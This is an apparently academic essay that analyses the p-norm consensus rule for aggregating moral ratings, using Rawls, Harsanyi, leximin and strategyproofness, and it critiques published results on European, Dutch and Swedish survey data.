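In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) warned economists that the maximin criterion for a fair distribution and the maximin rule for choice under uncertainty are "two very different things". The rule guides someone who does not know what will happen. The criterion, also called the difference principle, is a standard for institutions, and it would apply even if everybody knew who would hold which position. Maximin as a formula over welfare differs from both because it can rank any options, such as a car park and a bike lane that a city is choosing between.

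The difference principle doesn't apply to the city's choice, since the cyclists are not an income class and a bike lane is not part of the basic structure. The maximin rule doesn't apply either, because the city knows what each option would do. So only the formula supports the bike lane. Salas-Molina and colleagues use the example to illustrate Rawls, but he did not defend the formula as a rule for choices of this kind.

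Like the formula, the difference principle has the troubling feature that the smallest loss to the worst-off group outweighs any gain to everyone else. Rawls considered the objection that the justice of giving the better-off another billion dollars could depend on whether the poorest gain or lose a penny. He compared it to a known difficulty with the maximin rule. Suppose one option yields 0 in bad circumstances and n in good ones, while another yields 1/n in bad circumstances and 1 in good ones. When n is 2, the second option guarantees at least half a unit, and choosing it may be sensible. When n is a million, the maximin rule still recommends the second option, even though it guarantees only a millionth of a unit and the first could yield a million.

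Rawls replied that the difference principle is not meant for such abstract cases. In a competitive economy with equal liberties and fair opportunity, he expected that more people would acquire valuable skills and that this would reduce the rewards for those skills. No real policy would then offer a billion dollars at the cost of a penny. Utilitarians respond similarly to the charge that their theory might permit slavery, denying that slavery would ever maximise happiness. Rawls accepted that both theories depend on general facts about society, but thought his depended on them less. His reply is plausible for the institutions he had in mind, but it does not help anyone who uses the formula on its own, without liberties, opportunities or markets to rule out the extreme cases.

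### Harsanyi's counterexamples

Harsanyi tried to show that maximin leads to bad choices in ordinary life as well as in extreme cases. He imagined a New Yorker with two job offers, a dull and badly paid job in New York and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight the next day. The worst outcome of accepting the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so the maximin rule requires taking the New York job, however unlikely a crash may be. Anyone who always followed the rule could never cross a street. Rawls did not dispute the example, and later agreed that following the rule in general would be irrational.

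Harsanyi objected to the difference principle itself with a medical case. Two patients are critically ill with pneumonia, and a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one. The first is otherwise healthy and would recover fully if treated. The second has terminal cancer, and treatment would give him a few more months. Harsanyi claimed that the difference principle requires the doctor to treat the cancer patient, because he is the less fortunate of the two. Common sense and utilitarianism both favour the patient who would recover.

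Harsanyi's argument is too quick because it picks out the worst-off patient by his condition before treatment, whereas maximin compares the worst-off position in each outcome. Suppose the antibiotic would give the cancer patient six more months and the other patient 40 more years, and that their lives have gone equally well so far. Whichever patient the doctor treats, the other dies now, so the worst-off position is the same in both outcomes and maximin is indifferent. Harsanyi's verdict follows only if the cancer patient would be worse off than the other patient even when the other dies of pneumonia, perhaps because his earlier life was much harder.

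His example about education is more damaging. A society has resources left over after meeting everyone's material needs. It can spend them on advanced teaching for a gifted mathematician who longs for it, or on training for a person with a severe intellectual disability, who would gain only a minor satisfaction. Suppose teaching would raise the mathematician's welfare from 7 to 9, and training would raise the other person's from 2 to 2.1. The disabled person is the worst-off in either outcome, so maximin requires the training, even if a million mathematicians had to go without teaching.

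Harsanyi wrote this criticism in 1973, and Rawls answered it in 1974, before it appeared in print. As Harsanyi quotes him, Rawls said maximin was not meant for small-scale situations, such as how a doctor should treat patients or a university its students, and called it "a macro not a micro principle". Harsanyi thought this reply "singularly inept". In a postscript, he scaled the examples up to a national health service dividing its resources among hundreds of thousands of patients, and a government dividing its education budget among as many pupils. He asked whether Rawls believed that the basic principles of morality change once a situation involves more than a certain number of people.

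Harsanyi unfairly treated the distinction as one of how many people are affected. The constitution of an island with 500 inhabitants belongs to its basic structure, while a decision about one shipment of medicine may not, even if it affects a million patients. Rawls drew the line there because institutions shape people's whole lives in a way that single decisions within them usually don't. But a national education budget also shapes people's prospects, so a Rawlsian still has to answer the enlarged example.

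Rawls's difference principle compares income classes by their primary goods, and he assumed that all the citizens in question can cooperate fully in society over a complete life. A person with a severe disability therefore does not represent the least advantaged, and the principle does not require spending the whole budget on a trivial improvement for that person. But these restrictions also mean that the theory offers little guidance on some of the people who are worst off by any ordinary measure of welfare.

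Harsanyi's criticism therefore defeats maximin as a rule for every choice, but not the difference principle within the limits Rawls set for it. Rawls never defended maximin in the education example, replying instead that he had not proposed to use it there. Most of the actions that people rate in machine ethics, such as what to wear at a funeral, are small-scale choices of the kind he excluded, so his reply does not defend applying maximin to them.

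### Leximin

If the doctor's choice is a tie, maximin has the different problem of being indifferent between saving 40 years of life and saving six months, as long as somebody dies now in either case. The same thing happens whenever the lowest welfare is the same under both options. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol would have welfare of 3, 5 and 8 under one option, and 3, 7 and 8 under another. The second option is better for Bob and worse for nobody, but maximin favours neither because the lowest welfare is 3 under both.

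In 1970 Amartya Sen proposed the fix now known as leximin. If two options are equally good for the worst-off, leximin compares the second worst-off, then the third, and so on until the options differ. Under leximin, 3, 7 and 8 is therefore better than 3, 5 and 8, and the doctor should treat the patient who would recover. Rawls adopted the idea for the difference principle. In Shenoy and Martin's account, his version maximises the welfare of the worst-off representative person, then that of the second worst-off, and so on up to the best-off.

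Leximin compares positions regardless of who occupies them. Suppose a third option would give Ann 9, Bob 3 and Carol 7. In ascending order, its levels are 3, 7 and 9, so leximin ranks it above the option with 3, 7 and 8. Bob falls from 7 to 3 and Ann rises from 3 to 9, but the two lowest levels stay the same and the highest rises from 8 to 9.

If welfare can take any value on a continuous scale, no scoring function can always give the higher number to the option that leximin prefers. This matters for methods like the consensus rule, which scores each candidate and can produce ties at p = ∞. Leximin also doesn't resolve Harsanyi's education example. It considers the second worst-off position only when the options tie exactly on the worst-off position, so a gain from 2 to 2.1 for the worst-off person still outweighs any gain to a million others.

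## What the consensus rule does as p rises from 1 to infinity

For the five ratings −0.8, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the consensus is 0.3 at p = 1 and −0.15 at p = ∞. A machine that acts on the sign of the consensus would therefore treat the same action as right at p = 1 and wrong at p = ∞. The table gives the consensus, the total of the five disagreements and the largest disagreement for several values of p.

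| p | Consensus | Total disagreement | Largest disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 1.50 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 1.84 | 0.92 |
| 3 | −0.02 | 2.27 | 0.78 |
| 5 | −0.10 | 2.51 | 0.70 |
| 10 | −0.14 | 2.63 | 0.66 |
| ∞ | −0.15 | 2.65 | 0.65 |

Most of the change comes early. The consensus passes zero at a p of about 2.76, and beyond p = 10 it hardly moves.

### Median, mean and midpoint

At p = 1 the consensus is the median, the middle rating when all five are in order. Suppose x moves up by 0.01. It is then 0.01 further from everyone below it and 0.01 closer to everyone above it, so the total disagreement falls as long as more people are above x than below. It stops falling at 0.3, which has two people on each side. (With an even number of people, the total is the same anywhere between the two middle ratings, so there may be no single answer.)

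This argument depends only on how many people are on each side. The objector could have given a rating of 0.1 or −1, and the consensus would still be 0.3. At p = 1, as in a majority vote, the strength of the objection has no effect on the result, even though the formula includes the size of every disagreement. That is odd for a rule named after Bentham, who listed intensity first among the things that make a pleasure or pain matter.

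At p = 2 the consensus is the mean. A small change in x changes each squared disagreement in proportion to the disagreement itself, so the sum is lowest where the disagreements above and below x have equal totals. At 0.12 the objector is 0.92 below the consensus, and the other four people are 0.08, 0.18, 0.28 and 0.38 above it, which also adds up to 0.92. The strength of the objection now affects the consensus, so if the objector had given −1, the mean would have been 0.08.

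At p = ∞ only the largest disagreement counts, so the consensus is the midpoint between the lowest and highest ratings. Here the midpoint is −0.15, which is 0.65 from each, and moving it either way would increase the largest disagreement. The three people in between have no influence, and a thousand more people could rate the action 0.4 without changing the result.

One condition covers every finite p above 1. The consensus is the x at which

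Σ (rᵢ − x)^(p−1), over the people above x, equals Σ (x − rᵢ)^(p−1), over the people below x.

At p = 2 this compares plain disagreements, and at p = 3 it compares their squares. The objector's disagreement of 0.78 at p = 3 has a square of about 0.60, enough to balance the sum of the other four's squares. As p grows, the largest disagreement on each side increasingly outweighs the others on that side, and in the limit only those two count.

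Raising p does not always move the consensus steadily from one end result to the other. For the ratings −0.5, 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.5, the median (p = 1) and the midpoint (p = ∞) are both 0, but the mean (p = 2), supposedly a compromise between them, is 0.1.

### How numbers lose their force

The effect of p on a majority is easiest to see with two groups. Suppose m people rate an action 0 and k people rate it 1. For a consensus x between 0 and 1, the quantity to minimise is m·x^p + k·(1 − x)^p. Setting its slope to zero gives m·x^(p−1) = k·(1 − x)^(p−1), and rearranging gives

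x / (1 − x) = (k / m)^(1/(p−1))

for any finite p above 1. On the left is the distance from the first group divided by the distance from the second. On the right is the ratio of their numbers, with an exponent that shrinks towards zero as p rises. The table gives the consensus when one person says 1 and everyone else says 0.

| p | Nine against one | Ninety-nine against one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
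| 2 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| ∞ | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At p = 1 the formula does not apply, and the consensus is the larger group's judgement. At p = 2 the consensus equals the minority's share of the population. At p = 3 the exponent is one half, so a majority of nine to one has only the influence that a majority of three to one would have at p = 2. At p = 5 the same nine-to-one majority has only the influence that a majority of about 1.7 to one would have at p = 2.

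At any finite p, the number of people on each side still affects the consensus. For a single dissenter to bring the consensus up to 0.45, p must be about 12 against nine people and about 70 against a million. How close a given p is to Bentham or Rawls therefore depends on the size of the majority. Salas-Molina and colleagues found little difference between p = 3 and p = ∞ in a group of seven people, and they were right to limit that conclusion to their own data.

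In *Finding Our Moral Values*, Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso (2025) warn that p = 1 ignores minorities and p = ∞ ignores the majority, but their guidelines for choosing p list "no risk" of bias for values in between. The table of two groups shows this is too optimistic. One person in a hundred has almost no effect at p = 2, but at p = 10 has more than a third of the influence the other ninety-nine would have if unopposed.

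They also suggest an intermediate p for participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend public money. Wealthier residents are more likely to take part, and a higher p would partly correct for this by giving more influence to poorer residents' views. But a higher p gives more influence to anyone far from the consensus, whatever their income, including rich residents with unusual opinions. Weighting residents' views would correct the bias directly. If nine rich residents and one poor resident take part, in a town where the two groups are the same size, giving the poor resident a weight of nine puts the consensus at 0.5 even at p = 2.

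### Weights, people and single judgements

The two published ways of weighting disagreements can give very different results. Suppose a country with 80 per cent of a region's population rates an action 0, and a country with the other 20 per cent rates it 1. Lera-Leri and colleagues use a version in which weights lose their effect as p rises, and it gives a consensus of 0.20 at p = 2, 0.33 at p = 3 and 0.50 at p = ∞. Salas-Molina and colleagues use a version in which weights keep their effect, and it gives 0.06, 0.11 and 0.20 at the same values of p. This second version squares the weights at p = 2, so a country with four times the population counts sixteen times as much.

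A drawback of keeping the weights at p = ∞ is that the result depends on where the boundaries are drawn. If the larger country were divided into four equal regions that all rated the action 0, the consensus at p = ∞ would rise from 0.20 to 0.50, though no resident had changed their opinion. Under Lera-Leri and colleagues' version, the division would make no difference at any p.

When people judge several items, we must also choose whether to compare single disagreements or each person's total. Suppose Ann is 0.5 away from the consensus on each of four items, while Bob is 0.6 away on one and matches it on the other three. Bob has the largest single disagreement, but Ann's total is much larger, at 2.0 compared with Bob's 0.6.

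These measures can move the consensus in opposite directions. If Ann and Bob are on opposite sides of the consensus on the disputed item, moving the consensus 0.05 towards Bob reduces the largest single disagreement from 0.60 to 0.55 but raises Ann's total from 2.0 to 2.05. The move is therefore an improvement under a rule that minimises the largest single disagreement, but not under one that minimises the largest personal total. The second rule is closer to Rawls's concern, since he compared people's positions rather than their separate complaints.

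Lera-Leri and colleagues use the largest single disagreement at p = ∞. Salas-Molina and colleagues do the same in their own calculations, but they also reproduce an older model from González-Pachón and Romero with a constraint that first adds up each person's disagreements. As printed, the constraint would let disagreements in opposite directions cancel out, which is probably a sign error. At finite p, Lera-Leri and colleagues add the powers of all the individual disagreements, so Ann contributes more than Bob until p reaches about 7.6 and less after that.

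Abia Alonso and colleagues instead define one distance for each person, dᵢ, and raise the whole of it to the power p:

( Σᵢ dᵢ^p )^(1/p)

At p = ∞, the consensus rule minimises the largest distance between the consensus and any individual. The formula does not specify how to measure distance, so someone using it has to decide how to combine a person's disagreements on separate items, as well as how to combine different people's distances. One suggestion is to base the distance on how differently two sets of values would lead someone to act. For a budget, one could compare which projects each set would fund. That would suit a machine that has to make decisions, because a large difference in ratings may not change what it does, while a small one may reverse its decision.

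*Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) squares disagreements, as p = 2 does, but first divides each one by 1 − ω, where ω is the importance, between 0 and 1, that the person attaches to the value. Disagreements with people who care more therefore count for more. In the paper's example, four friends rate how well a private car serves safety, on a scale from 1 to 7. Their ratings are 7, 3, 3 and 1, and the importance they attach to safety is 0.2, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4 respectively. The ordinary mean is 3.5. With the adjustment, a single agreement for all four would be about 3.06, mainly because a disagreement with the second friend counts four times as much as an equal disagreement with the first.

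However, their method does not force all four to share an agreement. Each person sets a limit on how far an agreement may be from their own view, and the method forms groups whose members can agree within their limits. For the five ratings in the running example, the four people who approve might settle on 0.35 and leave the objector at −0.8. These two values describe the population better than any single number could. But a machine deciding whether to perform the action would still need a way to choose between the two groups.

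### Computing the consensus

Trial and error is enough to find the consensus when each item can be handled separately. Researchers use more general methods because they often need to handle thousands of judgements or impose conditions such as a valid ranking. Lera-Leri and colleagues use linear programming, which minimises a sum under linear constraints, at p = 1 and p = ∞, and take the weighted mean at p = 2. For other values they use iteratively reweighted least squares. Its basic form takes a weighted mean, gives each person a new weight equal to their disagreement raised to the power p − 2, and repeats until the answer settles. This may never happen. For the five ratings at p = 3, starting from the mean, the method alternates forever between 0.12 and about −0.20, although the right answer is −0.02. Lera-Leri and colleagues therefore chose a modified form that is guaranteed to converge.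 Salas-Molina and colleagues use second-order cone programming, an extension of linear programming that commercial software can solve.

### Many answers at p = ∞

A reliable method can still return an arbitrary answer at p = ∞. Suppose the same five people also rate a second action, at 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The largest disagreement over the first action is at least 0.65, so the consensus on the second action does not affect the overall maximum as long as it is within 0.65 of everyone's rating. Any number from −0.25 to 0.75 meets that condition. The consensus rating could therefore fall anywhere from mildly wrong to clearly right, although all five people consider the second action mildly right.

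Two papers by Lera-Leri and colleagues may contain an example of several consensus values being equally good at p = ∞. Both apply the rule to the same survey data from 34 European countries. For divorce, judged under the value of permissiveness, they report a consensus at p = ∞ of 0.234 in the 2022 paper and 0.159 in the 2024 paper, and they don't explain the difference. The countries' ratings for divorce run from −0.45 to 0.76, with a midpoint of 0.155. Countries disagree more about adoption by homosexual couples, where the largest disagreement with the consensus cannot be less than 0.775. Any consensus on divorce from about −0.02 to 0.33 would therefore give the same largest disagreement overall, and both published figures are in that range.

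Salas-Molina and colleagues' test illustrates how much unnecessary disagreement this can cause. At p = ∞, the largest disagreement was 4.00 and the average was 3.03. When they minimised a mixture of the scores for p = 1 and p = ∞, the largest disagreement was still 4.00 but the average was only 1.13. The first solution had therefore produced a much higher average disagreement without helping the people furthest from the consensus.

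Adding the two scores directly to form such a mixture gave the same result as p = 1 alone, because the total disagreement in their test was about 184 and the maximum was 4. They therefore divided each score by the lowest value it could take. Even with this scaling, the mixture does more than break ties. For the original five ratings, it gives a consensus of 0.2, where the largest disagreement is 1.0 instead of 0.65.

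A second step modelled on leximin would break the ties without raising the maximum. It would first make the largest disagreement as small as possible, then the second largest, and so on. In the example with two actions, the first action's consensus has to be −0.15, which determines all five disagreements about it. The remaining steps minimise the largest disagreement about the second action by setting its consensus to 0.25, midway between its lowest and highest ratings.

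When nothing links the items, this procedure gives the midpoint for every item, and the consensus for finite p approaches the same midpoints as p grows. The ties therefore come from setting p = ∞ in the formula, and a very large finite p would avoid them. Salas-Molina and colleagues' solution at p = ∞ satisfies the formula, but it is a poor guide to the consensus the rule approaches as p rises.

### Exaggerated ratings

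If people know how their ratings will be used, some may have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the objector's honest rating is −0.8 but he reports −1. At p = ∞ the consensus moves from −0.15 to −0.25, which brings it 0.1 closer to his honest rating. At p = 2 it moves from 0.12 to 0.08, so he gains less. At p = 1 it stays at 0.3 and he gains nothing.

The others can respond in the same way. At p = ∞, if the person who honestly rates the action 0.5 reports 1, the midpoint moves to 0. Neither person can then improve the result by changing their report, because each is already at an end of the scale. The consensus no longer reflects how strongly either of them feels, and the other three people still have no influence.

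The median gives nobody a reason to exaggerate. The objector is already below the median of 0.3, so reporting a lower number doesn't change it. He can affect the median only by reporting a number above 0.3, which could only move it further from his opinion. The same is true in reverse for the people above 0.3, and the person at 0.3 already has the result they want. Economists call a rule with this property strategyproof.

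In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin studied rules for cases where each person reports a single number and, on either side of their ideal, prefers outcomes closer to it. He showed that a rule that treats n people alike is strategyproof exactly when it takes the median of their n reports and n + 1 numbers fixed in advance. For five people, placing three fixed numbers at −1 and three at 1 gives the ordinary median. Placing four at −1 and two at 1 gives the second-lowest report, which would be 0.2 in the example. A designer can therefore make a rule more cautious about approving actions without rewarding exaggeration, but the mean and the midpoint do reward it.

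The consensus rule has the same form as the problem of where to build a public facility, in which each person reports a location on a line and the planner wants to keep their distances from the facility small. The median is strategyproof, meaning that no one can gain by misreporting. *Approximately Optimal Mechanisms for Strategyproof Facility Location* (2013) shows that its score is never more than 2^(1−1/p) times the lowest possible score. That factor is 1 at p = 1, about 1.41 at p = 2 and 2 at p = ∞, and no other deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee a lower one. In the five-person example, the largest disagreement at the median is 1.1, about 1.7 times the minimum of 0.65. A designer who wants the Rawlsian result but cannot trust the reports therefore has no deterministic rule with a better guarantee than the median, which is the Benthamite result.

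Honest differences in how people use the scale can cause the same problem as exaggeration. If the objector had expressed the same disapproval as −0.4, the midpoint would be 0.05 instead of −0.15, and the verdict at p = ∞ would change from wrong to right, while the median would still be 0.3. The rule at p = ∞ therefore relies most heavily on the highest and lowest ratings, where a difference in style or a deliberate exaggeration does the most damage.

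With several items, one can take the median of each separately. *Strategyproof Mechanisms for Euclidean Facility Location Problems under $L_p$-norm Social Cost* (2026) notes that this remains strategyproof when each person cares about the straight-line distance to the result, and proves that the bound of 2^(1−1/p) still holds for p of 2 or more. But the result may be a poor compromise even at p = 1. Suppose half of a group rates one action 1 and another 0, and the other half does the reverse. Every number from 0 to 1 is then a median for each action, and a rule that breaks ties downwards gives 0 for both, which is at a distance of 1 from everyone's ratings. A consensus of 0.5 for both actions would be better for everyone, at a distance of about 0.71.

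## What the rule produced on survey data

Researchers have demonstrated the consensus rule on data from a 2017 European survey, a 2020 Dutch consultation, and interviews with seven people about a Swedish forest. None of these studies aimed to discover what people value. Lera-Leri and colleagues call their European example a simplified illustration and say it gives no realistic insight into European values. The results do show how much p can change an answer on real data, and how much the answer depends on other choices.

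### Religion, divorce and adoption in Europe

The European Values Study asks people in many countries the same questions about their beliefs. In 2022 Lera-Leri and colleagues used answers to three of its questions from 34 countries. The first question is how important religion is in the respondent's life. The researchers took the share of people who called it important as the country's preference for religiosity over a second value, permissiveness. Georgia's figure is 0.94, so nearly everyone there finds religion important, but the survey never asked them to weigh religiosity against permissiveness.

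The other two questions supply the ratings of actions. Respondents rated divorce on a ten-point scale from never to always justified, and rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed that homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples. The researchers rescaled both sets of answers to run from −1 to 1. A country's rating of each action under religiosity is the average answer among its religious respondents, and its rating under permissiveness is the average among its non-religious respondents. The 2022 paper uses the parenting question as a proxy for views on adoption by homosexual couples, although someone could agree with the statement and still oppose adoption.

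Lera-Leri and colleagues repeated the calculation in 2024 for more values of p. The table gives their results with each country weighted by its share of the combined population of about 687 million.

| p | Preference for religiosity | Adoption, under religiosity | Divorce, under religiosity | Adoption, under permissiveness | Divorce, under permissiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.444 | 0.007 | 0.123 | 0.187 | 0.503 |
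| 2 | 0.495 | −0.128 | 0.111 | 0.059 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.521 | −0.154 | 0.080 | 0.015 | 0.364 |
| ∞ | 0.580 | −0.148 | 0.027 | −0.077 | 0.159 |

Permissiveness ranks above religiosity at p = 1 and p = 2, but below it at p = 3 and p = ∞. The rating of adoption under permissiveness also changes sign, from 0.187 to −0.077. The preference at p = 2 is an average weighted by population, so 0.495 is roughly the share of all the people in these countries who call religion important.

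At p = ∞ the preference depends on only two countries. Georgia has the highest figure, 0.94, and Czechia has the lowest, 0.22, and the midpoint is 0.58. The other 32 countries have no effect on the result, and neither does population, because this version of the rule loses its weights at p = ∞. The rating of adoption under permissiveness depends in the same way on Azerbaijan, at −0.85, and Iceland, at 0.70. Iceland has fewer than 400,000 people, yet it has as much influence on this number as Azerbaijan and more than Germany, which has none. (Being furthest from the consensus doesn't make either country the worst-off.)

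This is the only one of the four ratings with a single best answer at p = ∞. The next table compares each rating with the countries' own figures. Those figures have only two decimal places, so the midpoints and ranges are approximate.

| Rating | Lowest and highest country | Midpoint | Equally good answers | Published in 2022 | Published in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption, under religiosity | −0.83, 0.54 | −0.145 | −0.235 to −0.055 | −0.158 | −0.148 |
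| Divorce, under religiosity | −0.50, 0.56 | 0.030 | −0.215 to 0.275 | 0.029 | 0.027 |
| Adoption, under permissiveness | −0.85, 0.70 | −0.075 | −0.075 only | −0.077 | −0.077 |
| Divorce, under permissiveness | −0.45, 0.76 | 0.155 | −0.015 to 0.325 | 0.234 | 0.159 |

The 2024 figures are all within 0.005 of the midpoints, so they are probably close to what the rule approaches as p grows. For divorce under religiosity, the equally good answers lie on both sides of zero, so the formula at p = ∞ does not determine whether the consensus approves of divorce.

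The choice of weights can matter more than p. With equal weights for all countries, the rating of adoption under permissiveness is −0.054 at p = 1 and −0.077 at p = ∞, a change of 0.023. Switching from equal weights to population weights at p = 1 changes the same rating by 0.241 and reverses its sign. Lera-Leri and colleagues (2024) report the same trend under both weightings from p = 3 upwards, but at p = 3 this rating still has opposite signs, 0.015 with population weights and −0.029 with equal weights.

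With equal weights, the published preference at p = 1 is 0.504, and the researchers conclude that religiosity is barely ahead. That conclusion depends on an arbitrary choice, because the 34 countries have two middle figures, 0.48 for Lithuania and 0.51 for Russia, and any number between them gives the same total disagreement. Choosing 0.49 instead would have put permissiveness ahead.

### The transition point

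Lera-Leri and colleagues define a "transition point", the value of p at which the consensus is equally far from the Benthamite consensus (p = 1) and the Rawlsian consensus (p = ∞). They call the values below it the utilitarian zone and the values above it the egalitarian zone. A decision maker who picks p = 2.5, for example, can use the transition point to tell which end the result is closer to.

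For the preference between religiosity and permissiveness, the transition point is the p that gives the halfway number, which with population weights is 0.512, midway between 0.444 and 0.580. The published figures are 0.495 at p = 2 and 0.521 at p = 3, so the transition point is probably between 2.6 and 2.7. For the ratings of actions, the method measures one distance over all the ratings together, and the transition point is only slightly above 2. A p of 2.5 therefore counts as egalitarian for the ratings and utilitarian for the preference. The transition points differ because how fast a consensus moves depends on the spread of the judgements, which is different for each item.

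The ratings also change at very different rates as p increases. At their shared transition point, adoption under religiosity has covered about 84 per cent of the distance from its p = 1 result to its p = ∞ result, while divorce under religiosity has covered about 16 per cent. Giving both the same label hides this difference. The transition point also depends on which of the equally good answers at p = ∞ the software returned.

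Lera-Leri and colleagues advise decision makers to plot these distances first and then choose p, either below both transition points or above both. This would prevent someone from calling a p Rawlsian when it gives nearly the same answer as p = 1. But it also means choosing the supposed moral principle after seeing the results. In the European data, someone could choose p = 2 to make permissiveness win or p = 3 to make religiosity win. Fixing p in advance would prevent this, but decision makers would then have to choose p without knowing how far it would move the result.

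### A Dutch consultation on energy

In 2020 the municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân in the Netherlands asked residents what they considered important for future energy policy. Each participant divided 100 points among six policy options and wrote a reason for each option they gave points to. The most popular option, with an average of 29 points, was for the municipality to take the lead. Residents generating their own energy came second with 22, and becoming a major energy supplier to the rest of the country came last with 5.

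The designers of the consultation found five values that participants often mentioned: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination. Lera-Leri and colleagues used a method by Siebert and colleagues to estimate how each of 795 participants ranked them. The method starts with the same table for everyone, which has a 1 where a value is relevant to an option and a 0 where it is not. It then corrects the table for each person using the reasons they wrote. For example, if someone supports battery storage and mentions cooperation, the method marks cooperation as relevant to storage for that person, even though the starting table does not.

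A value's score is the sum of the points the person gave to the options for which it is relevant. Suppose someone gives the six options 30, 40, 10, 20, 0 and 0 points, and nature is relevant to the first, second, fourth and fifth. Nature then scores 30 + 40 + 20 + 0 = 90. The scores determine the ranking, and if two values tie, the one the person mentioned goes first. Nobody ranked the five values directly, so the rankings are inferences from points and short comments.

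The table gives the consensus position of each value, where 1 is the top of the ranking.

| p | Cost-effectiveness | Nature and landscape | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.14 | 2.53 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.91 |
| 3 | 2.31 | 2.65 | 2.95 | 2.96 | 2.94 |
| 10 | 2.74 | 2.89 | 2.99 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| ∞ | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

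Cost-effectiveness is first or joint first at every finite p, perhaps partly because the starting table marks it as relevant to all six options and leadership as relevant to only three. At p = ∞ all five values tie at 3, the midpoint between first and fifth place. This tie gives no information about the residents' priorities. The municipality could have predicted it without a survey, because in a large group somebody will nearly always put a given value first and somebody else will put it last.

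The same thing happens with the tables that link values to options, where every entry is 0 or 1. At p = 2 the consensus is the mean, which is the share of participants who made each link, so it distinguishes common links from rare ones. For example, 45.2 per cent sensibly connected leadership with the municipality taking the lead, 39.6 per cent connected self-determination with residents generating their own energy, and 34.9 per cent connected nature with concentrating large-scale generation in a few places. No link has a majority, so at p = 1 the consensus is 0 everywhere and no value is relevant to any policy. At p = ∞ it is 0.5 everywhere, because at least one person made each link and at least one did not.

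That difference shrinks gradually as p increases. About three of the 795 participants connected leadership with becoming a major energy supplier. At p = 10, the formula for two groups would give a consensus of about 0.35 on that link, compared with about 0.49 on the link that 45.2 per cent of participants made.

Lera-Leri and colleagues describe the effect of raising p as the drawback of moving away from the majority to include the minority. For the rankings, going from p = 1 to p = ∞ reduces the largest disagreement from three places to two and increases the average disagreement by 8 per cent. For the links, the largest disagreement falls from 1 to 0.5, while the average rises to 0.5 because everyone is now exactly 0.5 away from every entry. The researchers describe this rise in the average as sevenfold, though their published shares imply a starting average of about 0.09 and an increase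 of a little over five times.

Including the minority would leave the municipality with no ranking at all, even though average disagreement would rise by only 8 per cent. The residents with unusual priorities would also gain very little. Somebody who put self-determination first, for example, would get a consensus in which it is no more important than anything else.

The 2024 paper also identifies a "limit point", beyond which it treats every p as practically the same as p = ∞. For the Dutch rankings this is p = 13. Extrapolating from the table, cost-effectiveness would be at about 2.8 there, still ahead of the other values and noticeably below 3. The discrepancy arises because the 2024 definition depends on whether the score has nearly stopped changing as p rises. The 2022 definition depended on whether the consensus itself was close to the one at p = ∞, which is more useful to know.

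### Several agreements from the same data

In 2026 Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues applied their method, which allows several agreements instead of one, to the Dutch and European data. They set the limits on compromise themselves, using the distances between participants' views, rather than asking people how much compromise they would accept. For 876 participants in the Dutch consultation, the strictest limit produced 45 groups, many with only one member. Looser limits produced eight groups, then three, then one. The researchers preferred the version with eight. Becoming a major energy supplier is the best of the six policies in one of those groups and the worst in another.

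Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues report that people are closer to their own group's agreement than to a single consensus at p = 1 or p = ∞. This is almost bound to happen, since a person in a group of one has no disagreement. They suggest that the municipality could adopt different policies in different areas if the groups live in different places. Otherwise, it still has to choose one energy policy.

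At the middle setting, the European countries split into two groups, one mostly Eastern European but including Italy and Portugal, and the other mostly Western European. The paper attributes the higher ratings of both actions to the more religious group, but the countries' own figures indicate the opposite, so the labels are probably swapped. With the labels corrected, the agreed rating of adoption under permissiveness is −0.38 in the more religious group and 0.32 in the other. The consensus values in the earlier table range from −0.077 to 0.187, so they all lie between these two ratings.

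The method gives extra weight to disagreements over important values, and this weight becomes extreme as importance approaches 1. Georgia's importance figure for religiosity is 0.94 and Italy's is 0.66, so Georgia's ratings under religiosity count about 32 times as much as Italy's. This is a large advantage, given that the figure is only the share of a country's people who find religion important.

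### Mixing principles in a Swedish forest plan

The smallest data set comes from Lycksele in northern Sweden, where planners consulted different groups about how to manage a forest. Salas-Molina and colleagues used the answers of seven people who visit the forest for leisure. Each compared five criteria in pairs and stated how much more important one was than the other. The researchers used the data to test whether a single consensus could combine several values of p.

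In such comparisons, someone who finds one criterion seven times as important as another conventionally enters 7 for that pair and 1/7 for the reverse. Someone who finds them equally important enters 1 for both. The two people's entries differ by 6 in one direction and by only 0.86 in the other, although both differences express the same disagreement. At p = ∞, only the larger difference can affect the result.

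| Score minimised | Average disagreement | Largest disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 1.05 | 6.00 |
| p = 2 | 1.20 | 4.57 |
| p = ∞ | 3.03 | 4.00 |
| p = 1 plus p = ∞, unscaled | 1.05 | 6.00 |
| p = 1 plus p = ∞, rescaled | 1.13 | 4.00 |
| p = 2 plus p = ∞, with or without rescaling | 1.21 | 4.00 |
| All three, rescaled | 1.15 | 4.00 |

The averages appear to include the entries that pair a criterion with itself, where nobody can disagree. Without them, the average at p = 1 would be about 1.32. This does not affect the conclusion that the answer at p = ∞ caused needless disagreement.

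The unscaled mixture gives the same answer as p = 1 because of how fast each score changes, not because the two scores differ in size, as Salas-Molina and colleagues claim. On each comparison, the consensus at p = 1 is the median of the seven judgements. Moving it by 0.1 takes it 0.1 further from at least four people and at most 0.1 closer to the other three, so the total disagreement rises by at least 0.1. The same move reduces the largest disagreement by at most 0.1, so the sum of the two scores never falls. This also holds when several comparisons move at once, because the increases in the total add up while the largest disagreement falls by no more than the biggest single move. For any odd number of people with equal weights, the answer at p = 1 therefore minimises the unscaled mixture, whatever the sizes of the scores.

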